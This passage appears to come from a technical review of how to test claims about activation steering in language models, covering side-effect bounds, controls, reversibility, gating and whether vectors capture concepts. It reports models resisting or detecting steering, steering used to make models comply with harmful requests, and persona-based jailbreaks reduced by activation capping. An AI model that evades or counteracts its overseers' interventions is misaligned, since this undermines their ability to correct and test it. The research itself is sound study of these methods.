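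Mathematics can provide a real bound when the edit is small. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, derive one from Taylor's theorem, which approximates a curve by a straight line and limits the error. Let h be an activation and ψ(h) any smooth score that the later layers compute from it, such as the log odds of a correct answer. Adding αv changes the score by

ψ(h + αv) − ψ(h) = α J v + r, with |r| ≤ ½ M α² ‖v‖²

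J is the slope of the score at h, so αJv is the straight-line prediction of how much the score changes. M is an upper limit on how sharply the score curves anywhere between the old and new activations. The predicted change grows in proportion to the strength α, but the possible error grows with α².

To limit side effects, engineers could choose a direction v for which Jv is zero for the ability they want to protect, which removes the straight-line part of the effect on that ability. How much formality they give up depends on the angle between the direction that most increases formality and the direction that most affects the ability. At 90 degrees, they keep all of the straight-line gain in formality. At 30 degrees they keep half, and at 10 degrees only 17%.

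The error term remains. Suppose the protected score is the probability of a correct answer and M‖v‖² is 0.04. The largest possible side effect is then:

| Strength | Largest possible change in the probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.28 |

At a strength of 1, the bound limits the change in probability to 2 percentage points. At a strength of 8, the bound is at least 100 percentage points, which is the most a probability can change. The real side effect might still be small, but the bound no longer rules out a large one.

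Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are local and can become vacuous when an edit moves the activation far from the region where the approximation was calibrated. M has to hold throughout that region, so measuring the curvature at a few points isn't enough. The derivation also covers only one prompt and one point of intervention, whereas engineers usually add a steering vector at many tokens, and each changed word alters the model's later input. Cai and colleagues conclude that testing a range of strengths is still necessary.

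In practice, the straight line may work better than the worst case suggests. Ong and colleagues found only minor departures from it in the average effects they measured. But they had excluded strengths that made the text degenerate, and their averages may not show sharp reactions to individual prompts.

### Showing that the effect belongs to the chosen direction

Engineers compare the steered model with the unsteered one to set a limit on side effects, but that comparison can't show why the behaviour changed. If adding random vectors of the same size made the answers equally formal, the engineers couldn't conclude that their own vector had captured formality.

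Raj checked this at all 109 distinct settings in the study, using three kinds of control:

- *Same size.* Raj replaced the vector with 20 random directions of the same length. If they had worked as well, the size of the push would have been enough to explain the effect.
- *Shuffled labels.* Raj rebuilt the vector 20 times from the same examples, but swapped the two sides of each pair with a probability of one half. The subjects and format of the examples stayed the same, while the consistent difference between the two sides largely cancelled out.
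- *Same disruption.* A random direction may have little effect simply because the model barely responds to it. Raj therefore scaled random directions until they disturbed next-token predictions on 48 prompts about other behaviours as much as the real vector did. The match had to be within 10% in KL divergence, and 94.7% of attempts achieved it.

The real vectors shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.105 to 0.144. All three kinds of control stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that, on average, the effects came from what the vectors had captured about the behaviours. The evidence is weaker for any single setting, because a vector could beat all 20 random directions by chance about once in 21 tries. The results also don't show that the vector is the only direction that works, since different vectors can have the same effect.

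Reversing the vector is an easier check. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that weak steering sometimes improved scores it wasn't meant to affect. When they reversed the direction, the improvements disappeared or turned into losses, which suggests that the improvements depended on the vector's direction and not merely on disturbing the model.

The company should also measure the controls' side effects. If random directions raise harmful compliance as much as the formality vector does, a vector with a different meaning probably won't fix the problem, and the engineers should try a weaker push or another layer. The formality vector's side effects must still stay within the limit, because customers are exposed to the harm whether or not random directions cause as much.

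These controls are especially important when developers edit closed models, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, because outsiders can't repeat the experiment. If a developer claims in a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that an internal intervention changed a behaviour, readers need to know how strong the intervention was, what side effects it had at that strength, and what effects random directions had under the same conditions.

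### Comparing the vector with a prompt

The company could also write "Please answer formally" at the top of the prompt. Its engineers need to show that their vector does something this instruction can't, or does the same thing with less damage.

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They measured how clearly each answer expressed a chosen concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, and combined eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in fluency, maths, knowledge and safety. In their main prompt baseline, a language model writes a short instruction for each concept. No activation method at either model size expressed the concept more strongly than this baseline without also causing more side effects.

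The table shows the trade-off in some of their results for the smaller model. It gives the gain in concept expression on English prompts, then the loss in how well answers addressed the request, on English prompts and on prompts in four other languages. Both scales run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Lost relevance, English | Lost relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
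| LoRA, a light form of further training | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR, a trained intervention at all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer, vectors made by a second network | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The standard difference-of-means vector did worse than the prompt in every column. It strengthened the concept less than a third as much and reduced relevance more than twice as much. Changing the language barely changed the vector's effect on the concept but more than doubled the damage. Yang and colleagues found this with most methods, so a company with customers in several countries can't test side effects in English alone.

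A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, and Yang and colleagues argue that activation steering remains valuable because its adjustable strength makes such strong effects possible. An engineer who needs more of a concept than a prompt can produce, and can accept less relevant answers, has a reason to use A-PSR. That reason probably doesn't apply to formality, since Cheng and colleagues covered its full range on two small models with a prompt containing five sample stories.

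Two choices could have affected the ranking. Yang and colleagues gave the eleven side effects equal weight, but a company might care far more about refusals than about maths. They also applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20 in both models, and some might do better at a different layer.

Cai and colleagues reached a similar result with stricter targets. They tested whether three models would follow simple rules, such as writing only in lower case or using exactly one sentence. With the rule in the prompt, the models followed it 90% to 96% of the time. With the best internal method, they followed it 28% to 39% of the time. When the rule was to end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", every internal method scored zero on every model.

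Attempts to shorten a model's reasoning show why the comparison has to include side effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt cut the reasoning by 29.6% and lowered accuracy on maths problems from 50.6% to 47.2%. Of the internal methods, the one that shortened the reasoning most cut it by 22.8% and lowered accuracy to 33.8%.

Internal methods did win some comparisons. In conversations where the model had to use software tools over several turns, the best internal method beat prompting on all three models. The margins were small. Success rates were 10.5% against 9.5% on Qwen3-8B and 1.17% against 1.00% on Gemma-2-9B, where the difference was seven successes against six in 600 conversations. On judging whether an agent's next action was safe, one internal method beat prompting by 1 to 2 percentage points on two of the models.

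Engineers can use steering and prompting together. In the summarisation study, Braun and colleagues compared each method alone with the combination, using models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Steering generally had a stronger effect than prompting on small models, and the two were about equal on larger ones. Prompting hardly affected summary quality, but steering at strengths above 2 made the model first invent facts that suited the requested sentiment or topic, and then repeat itself. A fluency check could miss the invented facts, so anyone who steers summaries also has to compare them with the original article.

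Combining the prompt with the vector gave the strongest control, and at moderate strengths it also gave the best balance between control and quality. On Gemma-3-12B, adding the vector at a strength of 0.5 with a prompt changed the average sentiment about as much as adding it at 1.5 without one. Cutting the strength to a third would cut the squared term in the bound above to a ninth, which may explain why the combination works well if that term dominates the side effects. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the prompt also changes the activations that the vector is added to.

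The combination of a prompt and a steering vector needs its own safety test. When Braun and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B at moderate steering strengths, toxicity rose strongly only with the combination, so testing the prompt and the vector separately would have missed the increase. For the formality claim, the company should test the prompt, the vector and the combination on the same questions, adjust each until the answers are equally formal, and then compare the side effects.

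## Testing whether the effect can be reversed and corrected

Suppose the formality vector passes the company's tests, but after release the engineers learn that it makes refund answers curt, and they switch it off. This restores the original model's behavior in new conversations, but answers in a conversation already under way may stay stiff, because the model's next answer depends on everything written so far, including the stiff replies from when the vector was on.

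A claim that the effect is reversible could therefore mean any of these:

- *Removing the intervention.* With the strength at zero, the model computes what it computed before.
- *Applying the opposite.* A strength of −1 changes the output as much as a strength of 1 does, but in the other direction.
- *Restoring the earlier behaviour.* After the model has written text under steering, its later answers return to what they would have been without it.

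### Removing the vector or adding its opposite

A steering vector is easy to remove because adding it doesn't change the stored weights. Without it, the same prompt in a new conversation gives the same token probabilities as it did before steering, apart from rounding.

Removing a weight edit means restoring the old weights, and the model's behaviour doesn't reliably show whether this has been done. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) studied steering that researchers had written into the weights. After routine further training, the steered behaviour sometimes disappeared while the edit stayed in place, so an engineer who checked only the model's answers would have wrongly concluded that the edit was gone.

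Some edits keep affecting a model's output after the intervention ends, even though they don't change its weights. As a model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token at each layer. This cache saves it from processing the earlier text again. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the cache once, after the model has read the prompt, and the model then uses the changed entries to generate every later token. To remove the edit, engineers have to clear the cache and run the prompt again.

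Applying the opposite vector is less dependable. In the earlier example with two tokens, one unit of strength raises the first token's probability by 46 points, from 27% to 73%, but one unit in the other direction lowers it by only 22 points, from 27% to 5%. Real models have other asymmetries. *What Can We Actually Steer?* cites research in which models were often easier to steer one way than the other. When Raj's models wrote full answers, steering toward or away from hallucination increased it.

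Subtracting a steering vector at a later layer can cancel its effect within a single step of computation. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, added vectors for simple language tasks, such as translating a word into Spanish, and subtracted them at later layers. The layers in between had already computed with the altered activation, so the effect could have survived. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect vanished unless the subtraction came late, around layers 18 to 25 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. This is good evidence that the effect did not quickly become self-sustaining inside the network. But the model had not yet written any text under steering, and the influence of such text is harder to remove.

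Each meaning of reversal needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Pass criterion | Commonest false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the edit restores the model | Run the same prompts in new conversations before steering and after removal | Token probabilities match, apart from rounding; for a weight edit, the weights match too | The behaviour returns but the edit is still there |
| The opposite vector reverses the effect | Run the same questions at strengths of −1, 0 and 1 | On a stated share of questions, the two shifts have opposite signs and similar sizes | Garbled or evasive text scores as a reversal |
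| A conversation recovers | Steer three replies, switch off, and continue with fixed customer messages | By a stated reply, the target behaviour and the side effects are within tolerance of a conversation that was never steered | The tester starts a new conversation, which deletes the steered text |

Engineers might try to repair a conversation by adding the opposite vector for a few replies. This can bring the formality score back to normal but cause new side effects, so the repaired conversation has to pass all of the last test.

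### What remains in the conversation

The effects of steering can persist in both the text and the cache. The cache holds keys and values that the model computed while the steering vector was applied, so it can differ from the cache the unsteered model would build from the same text.

In one case, steering had almost no effect on later tokens through the cache. *VERS* (2026) steered reasoning models to stop expressing doubt by adding a vector only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. The researchers then ran each finished answer through the model twice, once with the vector and once without. The vector changed the probability of the token immediately after a steered break by a median factor of 793. For later tokens, the median ratio was 1.00, meaning no change. But the researchers added the vector at only about 1% of positions, and adding one at every token could have a larger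 effect through the cache.

The text already written may matter more. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards subjects unrelated to the question. They then had the unsteered model continue from the first 500 to 2,000 characters of the resulting off-topic answers, presented as the start of its own answer. The model explicitly restarted in only 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, although about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Some of the other answers may also have returned to the topic, because the count includes only explicit corrections such as "wait, that's not right".

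Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, came closest to the test in the table. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards empathy in the first turn of a text-message conversation and then stopped. People rated these conversations 3.37 overall on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.44 when steering continued and 3.08 without steering. Chebrolu and colleagues infer a "representational momentum" that carries the behaviour forward. The evidence is weak, because each condition had only 10 to 38 rated items and none of the differences was statistically significant. An automatic measure of positive sentiment rose from 0.33 in the baseline to about 0.78 both with continuous steering and with none, so something other than the vector caused most of that rise.

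Studies without steering give mixed hints about how much a conversation's past matters. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), a simulated user pressed models to accept a wrong answer, and a later instruction asked for a factual one. On the paper's measure, the effect remaining after this reset was 0.303, compared with −0.007 after a neutral conversation of the same length. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked how close models' activations stayed to those of their default assistant character. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on this measure. They conclude that this message matters more than the model's previous position. On that view, an ordinary question about a refund might be enough to bring the model back, though what users write also depends on the conversation so far.

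No published measurement appears large enough to show how long a steering vector's effect lasts after someone switches it off mid-conversation, so the company has to measure this itself. To find the cause of any lingering effect, it can run an extra version of the test that keeps the steered text but rebuilds the cache without the vector. If the model recovers, the effect came from the cache, and clearing the cache is enough to remove it. If not, the engineers have to rewrite or delete the steered replies.

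If the damage from steering accumulates, waiting makes it harder to repair. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations while keeping the cache. With contrastive activation addition, the share of replies that were fluent and showed the concept fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck in repetition loops. Switching the vector off at turn 20 would leave those loops in the text for the model to continue.

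### Correcting the strength by feedback

Engineers could adjust the vector's strength when steering misses its target, instead of switching the vector off. A feedback controller measures the output or an internal state, compares it with the target, changes the strength to reduce the difference, and repeats. If the target formality is 0.7 and an answer scores 0.5, the controller raises the strength and the model generates another answer.

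This simple rule is dangerous on anti-steerable questions, because each increase in strength widens the gap, so the rule raises the strength again until the text collapses. A usable controller needs a maximum strength and a rule for stopping when an increase widens the gap. Even a controller that steers in the right direction can still overshoot, as the models did when Cheng and colleagues corrected them in dialogue.

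*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* borrows the standard industrial solution, the PID controller, but runs the loop from layer to layer instead of from answer to answer. At each layer k, it measures a gap r(k), the difference between the average activation on texts with the wanted behaviour and the average on texts without it. The vector it adds at that layer is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

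The three constants K set how strongly each term counts:

- The *proportional* term pushes in proportion to the current gap. According to the paper, ordinary difference-of-means steering has only this term.
- The *integral* term adds up the gaps at all earlier layers, so a small gap that persists eventually produces a large push.
- The *derivative* term responds to how fast the gap is changing. While the gap is shrinking, this term is negative and eases the push.

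A proportional controller tends to stop short of the target. Suppose, in a simplified version of the paper's equations, that the gap to the target starts at 1, each layer's own processing adds 0.1 to it, and K_p is 0.5, so the vector removes half the gap at each layer. The gap shrinks toward 0.2, where the vector removes 0.1 and the next layer adds 0.1 back. The gap can't stay at zero, because the vector would then be zero too and the next layer would reopen the gap.

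Adding an integral term with K_i = 0.1 changes the result:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, proportional term only | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gap, with integral term | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The controller now passes the target. To cancel the 0.1 that each layer adds, the accumulated sum has to be 1.0, since 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1. But by the time the gap closes, the sum has reached 1.99. The sum falls only when the gap has the opposite sign, so the controller has to overshoot before the gap settles at zero. The derivative term is meant to limit the overshoot by weakening the correction while the gap is closing fast.

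The paper reports this pattern in Qwen2.5-3B and in an untrained network with 150 layers. With the proportional term alone, the gap levelled off above zero. The integral term removed the lasting gap but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term greatly reduced.

Steering also made the text less toxic, though by one of the two measures the reduction was smaller than the paper claims. On 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic language, a classifier rated 4.17% of Gemma2-2B's unsteered answers toxic and 0.51% of the steered ones. For Llama3-8B, the rate fell from 5.80% to 0.72%. The paper reports these eightfold reductions for both the classifier and a language-model judge, but in its own results the judge's rates fell from 13.42% to 2.90% for Gemma and from 15.00% to 4.36% for Llama, which are 4.6-fold and 3.4-fold reductions. The closest method without the extra terms had already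 reduced the classifier's rates to 0.68% for Gemma and 1.21% for Llama. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama.

The researchers also ran the opposite test, trying to make models answer harmful requests. PID steering succeeded more often than difference-of-means steering, by 1.3 percentage points on Llama3.2-3B and 5.8 on Gemma2-27B.

The controller measures the gap on training texts, and at run time it adds the same resulting vectors to every prompt without checking what the model writes, so these results don't show that it corrects individual answers. The feedback improves how engineers build the vectors, but the controller gets no feedback from the answers themselves. A company that claims to correct its model's errors needs to test that separately. The test should change the prompt in a way that disturbs the model's formality, let the controller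 run, and check whether the answer gets closer to the target than it does at the best fixed strength.

### Steering only when needed

Some methods look at the activations of the text in progress and leave most of them alone. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, put a gate at each steered layer. For each token, the gate calculates a number g between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the intervention to apply. With a steering vector, the edit becomes

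h → h + g αv

To train the gate, they collect texts that show the unwanted behaviour and neutral texts that steering should leave unchanged. They average the activations over each text and fit a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The gate value g is the classifier's estimated probability that an activation belongs to the unwanted group. Each token receives that fraction of the usual push, so a token with g = 0.05 receives 5% of it. In their example, a vector that makes an image generator draw pears acts only when the prompt is about fruit.

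The gate also provides a little feedback. If an earlier layer has already moved an activation away from the unwanted group, g is lower at the next layer, so the push is weaker. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that gating reduced toxicity with less loss of general ability than steering every token equally. But the method depends on the classifier and could misfire, as Siu and colleagues' conditional steering did for bias.

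Lu and colleagues use a threshold instead of a gate. They had models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and subtracted the average activation of the characters from that of the default assistant. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how assistant-like the model's current state is. Their intervention, activation capping, keeps each activation from falling below a minimum τ on this axis:

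h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis. Suppose τ is 5. An activation at 8 gives min(3, 0) = 0 and stays as it is. An activation at 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves it up to 5.

They set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their calibration data, which was close to the assistant's average. They applied it at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to draw out harmful answers, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They chose these settings by comparing many options on the same kinds of test, so the reduction on new prompts could be smaller.

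Capping guarantees that every token's activation ends up at or above τ at every capped layer, yet about 40% of the harmful responses remained. Without steering, these prompts drew harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time on the three models that Lu and colleagues tested. Even at 65.3%, a 60% reduction would leave about 26% of answers harmful.

Bounding an activation does not by itself bound the output. The cap limits the activation in one direction and leaves thousands of others unconstrained. Two characters in the study, an angel and a demon, were about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but the demon gave more harmful answers. To guarantee harmless answers, engineers would need to know that no activation above τ leads to harmful text, which is much harder than enforcing the cap. The bound that Cai and colleagues derived for small edits has a similar limitation.

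*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that cap thresholds calibrated on English text do not carry over to other languages. If a language's ordinary activations lie below the English minimum, capping changes answers that needed no correction. If they lie well above it, the cap may do nothing until the model has moved far from its usual state.

### When the model counteracts the edit

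A model can also return to its earlier behaviour while the steering vector is still applied. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, while strengthening a sparse-autoencoder feature for an unrelated subject. They set each feature's strength so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. When asked about probability while being steered towards body positions, Llama-3.3-70B wrote about standing and sitting, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability. A judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75, deducting points for a stray reference to optics.

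Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials, so the restarts were a response to steering. Steering with vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate, 3.6%, so the effect is probably not specific to sparse autoencoders. Five models from two families are too few to determine whether size, design or training explains the difference between Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller models.

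Off-topic text can itself trigger a correction, which explains much of the larger model's recovery without assuming that the model detects the intervention. When the researchers gave the off-topic text to the unsteered model, it restarted more often (7.0% to 13.5%) than the steered model did on matching prompts (2% to 3%).

The model's improvement after a correction is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues scored how well the steered model stayed on topic. It scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after a passage of clean on-topic text, and 54.5 after its own corrections. On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The correction's wording may account for the rest, or something inside the model may be opposing the steering. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features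 did not reduce it.

For the formality vector, 3.8% probably overestimates this problem, since a formal answer about shoes is still on topic. The system prompt could matter more. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. A company with a similar instruction in its system prompt should test the vector with that prompt in place. It should also compare the effect at the beginning and end of long answers, because a judge that looks for explicit restarts will miss a gradual return to the old style. Such a return may not happen, since steering in *VERS* removed 99% to 100% of detected doubt at every position up to the fiftieth paragraph.

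Models may also be able to report an intervention. McKenzie and colleagues cite introspection research in which models sometimes detected that someone had altered their activations, and researchers can train models to detect steering. But a model can detect an edit without resisting it, and training can increase attempts to resist without making them more likely to succeed. When McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

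Detection still matters for anyone who uses steering as a test. Suppose a safety team adds a vector to find out whether a model would give harmful advice in some unusual state. If the model can detect the vector, its answers may be a reaction to the edit, which would make them weaker evidence of what it would do if it reached that state without steering. To check for this, the team can ask the model whether anything has altered its activations, in separate runs with the target vector, a random vector and no vector. If it answers "yes" equally often in all three, the answers give no sign of detection, though the model could still react to an edit that it doesn't report.

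## What a single successful intervention does and does not show

Suppose the engineers add the formality vector once, at a strength of 1.2, and the answer about the shoes changes from "Sure, you've got thirty days!" to "You may return the shoes within thirty days of purchase." If the prompt was the same both times and the model always took the most likely next token, the vector was the only difference between the two runs, so it caused the change. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it covers only one model, one prompt, one layer and one strength.

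Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a model's internals by the evidence they need, using three levels from the theory of causation. Their example is refusal:

- *Association.* Certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses. This shows that someone can predict refusals from that layer.
- *Intervention.* Editing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows that the edit affects refusal under the conditions tested.
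- *Counterfactual.* On one particular prompt that got past the model's refusals, a particular edit would have made it refuse. This holds for that run, and extending it to other prompts requires knowing how the model works.

Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues add that a successful intervention doesn't show that the edited activations are the mechanism the model uses to refuse, or that the edit will work on new kinds of attack. Steering with a vector can change a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that vector to produce it.

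### "The vector is the concept"

Many different vectors can have the same effect on a model's outputs. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and only the first affects how formal the model's answer is. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) then makes the answer equally formal, although the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.20. Testing the answers therefore can't establish which one is "the formality direction". The choice still matters if engineers use the vector for something else. For example, a formality detector built from (1, 5) would mostly measure the second number, which doesn't affect formality.

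Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general argument. They use the same straight-line approximation as Cai and colleagues, in which a small edit changes the scores by about αJv. Here J is a matrix that holds the slope of every token score with respect to every number in the activation. Suppose some direction v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

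J(v + βv₀) = Jv

for any number β. Infinitely many vectors therefore change the outputs exactly as v does, and the outputs cannot identify one of them as the right one.

The proof holds only where the straight-line approximation does, and only if some directions have no effect. J has a row for each token in the vocabulary, often more than 50,000, and a column for each of the 4,096 numbers in the activation, so there may be no direction with exactly zero effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and a direction goes undetected only if it has no effect on any of them.

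To estimate how much of the activation space has no effect on the output, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied over 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B they counted only 57 to 63 active dimensions. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so more than 95% of the space would have appeared inactive regardless of how the model works. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions in which activations rarely vary are the ones that don't affect the output.

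Their experiments are more useful than the dimension count. They built vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, added a random perpendicular direction to each, and had classifiers score the outputs on 100 new prompts. They compared the original and altered vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

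But the added direction had a length of only 1. If a steering vector is 10 long, adding this direction turns it by less than 6 degrees, too little to expect much effect. In a separate check, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a direction as long as the steering vector, which turns the vector by 45 degrees, and measured the change in next-token scores. The direction was not inert, since adding it changed these scores 85% to 105% as much as the original steering had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama.

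They are reassured by a comparison with random vectors of the same length as v. Adding the right-angled direction changed the token scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector did. Geometry alone would give similar ratios. A random vector is nearly at right angles to v, so by Pythagoras it lies about √2 times as far from v as the altered vector does. If the model responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, and the ratios for Qwen run from 0.67 to 0.73.

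Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each vector with one made by a different method, the first principal component. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so the pairs pointed in very different directions, yet d never exceeded about 0.25. Two vectors that both did almost nothing would also look equivalent, so repeats of this test should report how far each vector moves the score from its value without steering. In a test across different kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

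The evidence suggests that vectors that differ clearly can get similar scores for a trait, even if they don't produce identical outputs, so a good score is not enough to show that a vector is the model's own concept. This is compatible with Raj's finding that real steering vectors beat matched random ones, because a direction that has no effect alone may also not weaken the effect of a working vector when added to it.

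To narrow down the candidates, researchers need a test that gives different results for different candidates. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. For formality, the engineers could use each candidate vector to detect formal text, or delete that direction from the activations and check whether the model can still write formally. They also need suitable examples, because if the formal text in every training pair is also the longer one, no analysis of those pairs can separate formality from length.

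### "The model now computes from a different state"

A stronger claim is that the vector changes something the model represents, such as whether the conversation is formal, and that the model then uses the changed value to produce its output. To test this, a researcher has to know what should follow from the change. Nobody has a rule for what follows from "formal", so Shih and colleagues built a task that has such rules.

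Shih and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a series of moves on a small grid and write down the state after each one. The state consists of a square, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, 0 or 1, which also depends on their order. They used two versions of the task, quaternion and dihedral, named after the mathematical groups that supply the rules for the bit. Then they took a token where the text gave the hidden bit and edited its activation at layer 12 to hold the opposite value, without changing the text.

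If the model reads its state from that activation, it should apply the next move to the edited bit. It did so 80% of the time in the quaternion version and 91% in the dihedral one, compared with about 2% after equally complex edits in random directions. Shih and colleagues also had to rule out that the edit simply inserted an answer:

- They kept the edit the same and changed the next move. The model's next state changed to match the new move.
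- They copied in an activation from a run where a different move had followed, so that the old continuation and the current move called for different answers. In the quaternion version, the model followed the current move 80% of the time and the old continuation 20%.

The edited value also lasted. When the model wrote its own running states, its final answer agreed with the edit in 72% of quaternion cases and 85% of dihedral cases. These figures cover only the runs in which the model had made no mistake before the edit, which were 46% of quaternion runs and 77% of dihedral runs. The quaternion version also fell just short of the success threshold the researchers had set for the first step.

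This is good evidence that an edit can change a value the model then uses. But Shih and colleagues had trained the model to write that value down. The same edit had no such effect on the original model, or on a copy trained to give only final answers.

They then tested ordinary steering on two simple language tasks, using function vectors, which average the output of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task with ten examples. They shuffled the example answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, then measured how far each intervention moved the model towards the right answer. As a reference, they substituted the last token's activation from the unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. The table gives each effect as a share of this reference.

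| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, all remaining layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Vector for a different task, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |

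The "natural size" is the typical distance between the activations from the correct and shuffled prompts. At its usual strength, the function vector was 77 times the natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. The vector worked, but the model's actual activation at that layer during the task had almost no effect, so the vector can't have worked by recreating that activation. In Qwen, a vector for a different task did slightly better than the right one, so the effect there wasn't specific to the task.

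The figure of under 2% shows less than it may suggest. The reference has an advantage because its last substitution sets the activation from which the model calculates its token scores, which nearly gives the model the answer. A substitution at one layer leaves the shuffled examples available to all later layers, which may well undo its effect. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and they point out that the model may represent the task elsewhere or across several activations.

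The answers alone would not have shown the difference between the two kinds of edit. On the quaternion task, the researchers' function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. Yet only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that they had identified as holding the hidden bit. This doesn't prove that the vector bypassed the bit altogether, because a later layer might still convert the change into the right internal value.

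The engineers could run the easier half of this study on the formality vector by measuring how far apart activations lie in naturally formal and naturally casual conversations, then comparing that distance with the length of the vector they add. If the vector works only at thirty times the natural distance, they have a way of producing formal text but little reason to say that the model now represents the conversation as formal.

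### "The behaviour itself was steered"

Success on a multiple-choice test is also open to doubt, because the vector may steer the model towards an answer's label instead of its meaning. Tan and colleagues found traces of this even after randomising which letter stood for the target behaviour. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, measured it directly by keeping a vector fixed and changing what the letters meant.

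They used NormBank, a dataset of situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. They built their vectors with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Suppose a vector is meant to push the model from "taboo" towards "expected", and the test uses A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. The model should favour A if the vector affects its judgement, but C if the vector only makes it prefer a particular letter.

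The table gives the average results for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. The scores are differences in log probability, so a shift of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target over its alternative by about 100.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as when building the vector) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
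| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

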